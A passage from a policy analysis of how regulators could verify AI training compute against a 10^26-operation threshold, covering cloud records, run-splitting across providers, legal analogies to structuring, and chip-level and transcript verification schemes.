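He first needs a reason to investigate, which would most likely come from an employee. An engineer could tell him that the research job exists and what its logs are called. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer, as described earlier.

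*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system modelled on the approval of new aircraft. The dispute would come earlier under this system, because a company would need permission before any training run above a large compute threshold. The regulator would also monitor the run. It would still have to find companies that never applied, so the paper calls for better ways to track compute and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

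### What cloud companies know and report

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that cloud companies already record the hardware a customer orders, how long they use it, network traffic and energy consumption. Some also record how busy the chips are. They don't collect the customer's code, data or training settings, because that would violate the customer's privacy. Their records could therefore provide much of the evidence needed to establish how much compute the developer used, but little evidence of which jobs contributed to the model.

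*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommended that both cloud companies and developers report large-scale training, which would let a regulator compare the two accounts. A narrower US government proposal, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

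The cloud industry opposed the proposal, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. During an earlier consultation, some commenters had told BIS that skilled hackers would get around identity checks, and most commenters were worried about the cost. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. BIS accepted that some companies would face costs. It proposed to let them adapt their checks to their size and risks, and to exempt those with good security programmes.

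The complaint about hackers is reasonable when someone rents a few servers under a false name, but less convincing when they rent 30,000 chips, because a cloud company will want to know who will pay a bill of about $130 million.

The rule never took effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted, and the part about AI training relied on the 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. Even in force, the rule would not have helped in the invented case, because the developer is American.

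Newer federal rules also focus on foreign customers. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), exporters seeking licences to sell certain chips to China must require the recipients to screen their customers. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is an export control and doesn't require a cloud company to report that an American customer may have trained a model above 10^26.

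### Splitting a run between cloud companies

The developer could have made the cloud records less informative by renting 30,000 chips from one company for 45 days and 30,000 from another for the next 45. Each company would have seen enough chip time for about 8.1 × 10^25 operations. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting cash payments to avoid a bank report. A developer can also run parts of the job at several companies at the same time, or disguise training as other work.

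*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says that one cloud company can fairly easily detect a run divided among its own data centres, but that combining records from several companies is much harder. It adds that the difficulty of finding more than ten companies with enough chips limits this kind of evasion somewhat. That difficulty helps only when the run is many times larger than the threshold. A developer could split a run of 1.6 × 10^26 between just two companies and stay below 10^26 at each.

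Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies report large jobs to a central body, using code numbers in place of customers' names. The body could then notice when a customer stopped a job at one company and began a similar one at another the next day. The second company would also have a record of the large upload of partly trained parameters. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, assuming that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training. They don't expect to stop every evader, and would count it as a success if hiding a training run made it take three years or more.

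Training across ordinary internet connections could undermine that assumption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents. Training those models took far fewer than 10^26 operations, and it is unclear whether the method will work at that scale.

### How other laws treat splitting

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. They must add together any transactions that they know one person made on the same day. Splitting a transaction to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money is legal. Prosecutors have to prove that the person intended to avoid the report, but not that the person was hiding anything else.

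Merger law relies more on adding transactions together. Under US rules, a buyer generally adds the shares it already holds in a company to those it is about to buy. The authorities also look at the substance of a deal and disregard any arrangement made to avoid notification. The EU treats several deals between the same parties within two years as one, whatever the reason for dividing them.

The state AI laws already add together the stages of training for one model, so moving the second stage to another cloud company has no legal effect and only makes the total harder to discover. These laws lack an express rule about purpose. Such a rule would help when a developer divides the work among subsidiaries or labels part of it as research.

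Legislators should word such a rule to apply only when a developer uses more than 10^26 operations on one model and arranges them to look like less. A person who withdraws $9,000 because that is all they need has not split a larger withdrawal, and a developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations to avoid the law really has trained a smaller model.

### Shavit's scheme for checking chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips themselves should keep evidence about training. The scheme works as follows:

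1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the parameters in its memory. The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that changes if the parameters change but doesn't reveal them.
3. The developer keeps a "transcript" of each training run, including the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
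4. Inspectors choose some chips and read their stored fingerprints.
5. For each fingerprint, the developer produces the transcript of the run that created those parameters. Inspectors repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript is genuine.
6. The inspectors use the transcript to calculate the compute and see whether the run followed the rules.

In the invented case, the research job would have left fingerprints on the chips. If the developer had supplied only the pretraining transcript, those fingerprints would not match anything in it. Each transcript must also start from random parameters or from a model the developer has already declared. Otherwise, the developer could report one long run as several short ones.

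Inspectors wouldn't have to examine many chips. Suppose 30,000 chips in a national stock of a million had been used in an undeclared run, and each had kept a fingerprint. A random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The harder requirements are that governments track the chips and that manufacturers make the software resistant to tampering.

### What researchers have built and tested since

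Most work since 2023 has been on the fifth step, checking a transcript without repeating the whole run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for the data the developer lists, the developer probably skipped some of that data. They tested the method on small language models, and their checks added as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. They say the checks are not provably secure and that the inspector must see the data and parameters.

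Repeating part of a run gives stronger evidence, but the result won't match exactly because small differences in hardware and software slightly change the calculations. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore says that "a hash mismatch proves nothing". An inspector has to judge whether the result of the repeated segment is close enough to the recorded one.

*SciCheck* (2026) does this by dividing the run into short segments. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the checkpoints before anyone knows which segments the inspector will repeat, so it can't prepare only those. The inspector then measures how far the repeated result is from the recorded one, relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment. *OVIG* (2026) also replays chosen intervals. Its users can shorten the intervals to locate a problem more precisely, but they must then store more evidence.

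Random checks work well against a developer that has invented much of its transcript. If a fifth of the segments are false, 20 checks will find at least one about 99% of the time. But a developer that wants to understate its compute would hide real training instead. It could conceal the whole 15-day research job in one of 1,000 segments, and 20 random checks would have only a 2% chance of including that one. Inspectors should therefore also look at how far the parameters moved in every segment, as Choi and colleagues do, because 15 days of hidden training would probably cause an unusually large jump.

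Even a perfect replay would miss some compute that may count toward the threshold. It could confirm that the model trained on 10 trillion tokens of rollouts, but not that the developer generated 30 trillion and discarded the rest.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more direct count. A secure processor beside each chip would attach a "receipt" to every result, recording the operations that produced it. Adding up the receipts from the random starting parameters to the finished model would give the total training compute. This is a design for future hardware, and it would still need a legal rule about which operations to include, such as whether to count recomputation, which repeats operations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a developer could hide other work in the gap between the operations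 performed and those the training needed.

### Trade secrets, cost and small companies

The records in this case would reveal valuable information, including the model's size, the amount of training data and the results of failed experiments. A developer could reasonably object to giving them to a state office that competitors or foreign spies might try to break into. The attorney general can reduce the risk by asking for summary logs first and requesting checkpoints only if the logs don't settle the classification. A court can also restrict who may see the records.

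*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for a customer to check the fine-tuning of a proprietary model by rerunning parts of it inside protected hardware. A regulator could use the same method without taking a copy of the model.

A zero-knowledge proof would reveal even less, because it proves mathematically that a calculation is correct without disclosing the private data behind it. The main problem is how long the proof takes to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image model called VGG-11, and a large run has many thousands of steps. The paper's own method is much faster because it certifies the outcome of training rather than each step, but this also means it can't show how many operations the training took.

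Keeping ordinary records costs much less than repeating parts of the run. Developers already keep scheduler logs, invoices and many checkpoints, so the main expense is storing them for longer and paying experts to read them. At $2 per chip-hour, the 45 days of pretraining cost about $65 million. Choi and colleagues checked small models for 1.3% of the training cost. If that percentage held at this scale, checking the pretraining run would cost about $840,000.

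The state could use chip time to exempt companies far below the threshold from keeping further records. Even at its full 8-bit speed, which no real run achieves, an H100 needs 14 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. A company that has spent less than $28 million on H100s at $2 an hour can't have reached the threshold on its own, so the state could exempt it unless it had built on another company's model. The cutoff should be in operations rather than hours or dollars, because newer chips do more work in an hour.
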